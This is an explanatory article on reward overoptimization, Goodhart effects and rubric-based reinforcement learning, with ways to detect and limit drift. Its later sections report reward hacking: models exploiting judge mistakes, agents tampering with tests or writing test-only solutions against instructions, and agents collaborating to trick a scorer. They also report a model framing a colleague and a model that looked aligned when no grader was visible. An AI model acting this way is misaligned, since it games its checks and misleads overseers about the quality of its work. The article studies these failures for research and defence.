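The gain can disappear when extreme errors are more common. Suppose a grading program is accurate except that one answer in 1,000, whatever its quality, triggers a fault that adds 10 points. A developer who keeps only answers above a minimum score gets these results:

| Minimum score | Average target value of the answers kept |
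|---|---|
| 2 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 |

Only about 3 answers in 100,000 deserve a score above 4, but about 100 in 100,000 get one because of the fault. Raising the minimum from 2 to 4 therefore removes nearly all the good answers and keeps the faulty ones.

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the minimum score eventually makes the answers kept no better on average than answers chosen at random. If extreme errors are rare enough and the target has no upper limit, the average target value instead keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much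 optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and proves that the tail of the error determines which one applies.

Developers often try to prevent such problems by penalizing *KL divergence*, which measures how far a trained model's choice of answers has moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not work when scores are heavy-tailed. A model could give its usual answers nearly all the time but, once in 10,000 attempts, give an answer overrated by a million points. This would raise its average score by 100 while barely changing the average quality of its answers.

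The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. The error in a rubric score between 0 and 1 is also bounded, which rules out the most extreme case. But the grading fault above always added the same 10 points and still ruined the selection. The reassuring results for light tails also assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

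### What the score leaves out

A score can also cause harm without any random error. Suppose a hospital employee has 12 hours to write a leaflet and divides them among accuracy, completeness and clarity. The leaflet's value is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each, so each extra hour on an attribute adds less than the one before. The hospital's rubric adds up the square roots for accuracy and completeness but omits clarity.

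| Hours on accuracy, completeness and clarity | Rubric score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The rubric would at first improve the leaflets of an employee who used to spend too long on clarity. After the equal split, every further gain in the score reduces the value. The first two hours taken from clarity lower the value by only 0.11, but the last two lower it by 0.99. A hospital that saw scores and quality rise together for months could therefore wrongly conclude that they always would.

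In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version. They assume that all the attributes compete for limited resources and that the surrogate increases with some of them and ignores the rest. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. In the leaflet example, the damage is limited because nobody can spend less than zero hours on clarity. They also identify conditions under which the loss has no limit if the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

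Their example is a content recommendation website whose total value depends on advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Optimizing any two of these eventually pushes total value below its starting level. The model doesn't apply to attributes that require no resources to maintain. If clear leaflets took no longer to write than confusing ones, omitting clarity from the score would not give the employee a reason to neglect it.

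### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of rise and fall with language models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. They then optimized the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score. Both rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

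They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning, it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first curve peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero when d = 5. The researchers proposed the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

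Larger reward models and more comparisons raised gold scores, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons helped very little. Making the trained model larger didn't make overoptimization worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, since independent normal errors alone can't make it fall.

The experiments used GPT-3 models, so their exact curves may not apply to current systems. They also treated the gold model's preferences as correct. Real people sometimes choose an answer that only looks good, so optimizing for their preferences has an extra source of drift that this study didn't measure.

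### How models exploit rubrics

Rubrics make the criteria explicit, but a model can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, checked the results.

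Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. For example, a judge might accept an answer that names a drug's risk but doesn't give its likelihood. Another fifth came from accepting an answer that was merely on the right topic. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

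Training with a better judge didn't correct the rubrics' flaws. When the panel used the medical rubrics, it preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

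This resembles the leaflet example. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to verify correctness or that penalize unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The study doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline. Its judges were also all models, and doctors might have disagreed with them.

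In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors in scoring the best answers do the most damage. In their mathematical model, training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β now sets the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the factor for an answer with a reward of 1 is about 148 times the factor for one with a reward of 0.5. The trained model therefore gives mostly high-scoring answers, and the reward has to distinguish between them.

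GPT-4.1 improved each rubric by comparing two very good answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. In one medical case, the new criterion required the answer to say that the patient needed urgent imaging. Using several pairs of varied, very good answers raised the trained model's HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351. Performance still declined with longer training, but much later than with the original rubrics. The improved rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference between two strong answers only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, counting ties as errors.

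### Effects beyond the exploited score

Learning to exploit one score can change how a model behaves on other tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks at Anthropic also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this with publicly available models. They got models to cheat consistently, but the wider effects varied. One version framed a colleague in 71% of trials in one test, but its misbehavior rate averaged 14.8% across all tests. In one setup, the largest model misbehaved less after learning to cheat.

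Such effects can be hard to find. The model that Anthropic trained in environments that allowed cheating attacked simulated systems, but *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving.

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Newer models often consider how to satisfy their grader. OpenAI reports that several leading models, while still in training, explicitly reasoned about what the grader would reward without special prompting. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents often write solutions that work only for the tests or tamper with the tests, sometimes despite instructions not to. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found that agents in a security test took a strong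 interest in how it was scored and worked together for days to trick the scorer (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

### Detecting drift

The most direct way to detect drift is to have people judge a random sample of whole outputs without seeing the scores or the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of models instead of people, and the panel preferred the original model only when it judged without rubrics, which shows the value of hiding the rubric. People are slow and sometimes disagree, and a small sample will usually miss rare problems.

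A second automatic check can cover more outputs, as long as developers keep it out of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the same test answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another developer. A growing gap between the two scores is a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues saw such a warning on HealthBench when they trained with GPT-4o mini. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising.

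A withheld check gradually loses its value if developers keep choosing whichever version of a model does best on it, because choosing this way also optimizes for the check. The check may also omit the same things as the training score, or fail to create the situations in which a model misbehaves. Anthropic says its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the four real break-ins. It has since added tests aimed at that behavior, including one with no permitted solution.

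In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases so that the researchers could identify when a model began to exploit them. They then explored whether an agent could find that moment from the training logs. Planting biases lets researchers test a detector, but real judges may have biases that the test doesn't cover.

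### Limiting drift

One remedy is to revise the criteria before the damage becomes serious. In the leaflet example, a hospital that noticed clarity suffering at 5, 5, 2 could add clarity to the rubric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, people can gain from optimization if they update the surrogate as conditions change. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

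Developers can also repair a rubric before training, which is the aim of *RubricArmor* (2026), or add criteria during training to address new faults as they appear. All these methods depend on a person or model noticing what is missing, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that better criteria may only delay the decline.

Another option is to optimize less. In the leaflet example, stopping at 5, 5, 2 would avoid most of the harm. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training score keeps rising. A KL penalty didn't solve this for Gao and colleagues. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and the gold score was no higher for a given amount of change in the model.

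Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But it tests how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

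*Rubric Dropout* limits optimization by removing randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so the model has less opportunity to adapt to one fixed list. Dropping criteria can't help with a fault that none of them cover.

Finally, developers can combine several surrogates. If two judges make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging their scores raises the multiplier in the selection example from 0.80 to 0.89. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier rises only to 0.82. Combining reward models has reduced overoptimization in experiments based on Gao and colleagues' setup, even when a quarter of the training comparisons had the wrong label.

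But the two judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared tended to make the same kinds of mistakes, so combining similar judges may help less than you would expect from their number. If two leaflet rubrics both omitted clarity, the employee would still spend no time on it, however accurately judges applied them. Testing whether patients can follow the leaflet would help more than adding another judge who uses the same rubric.
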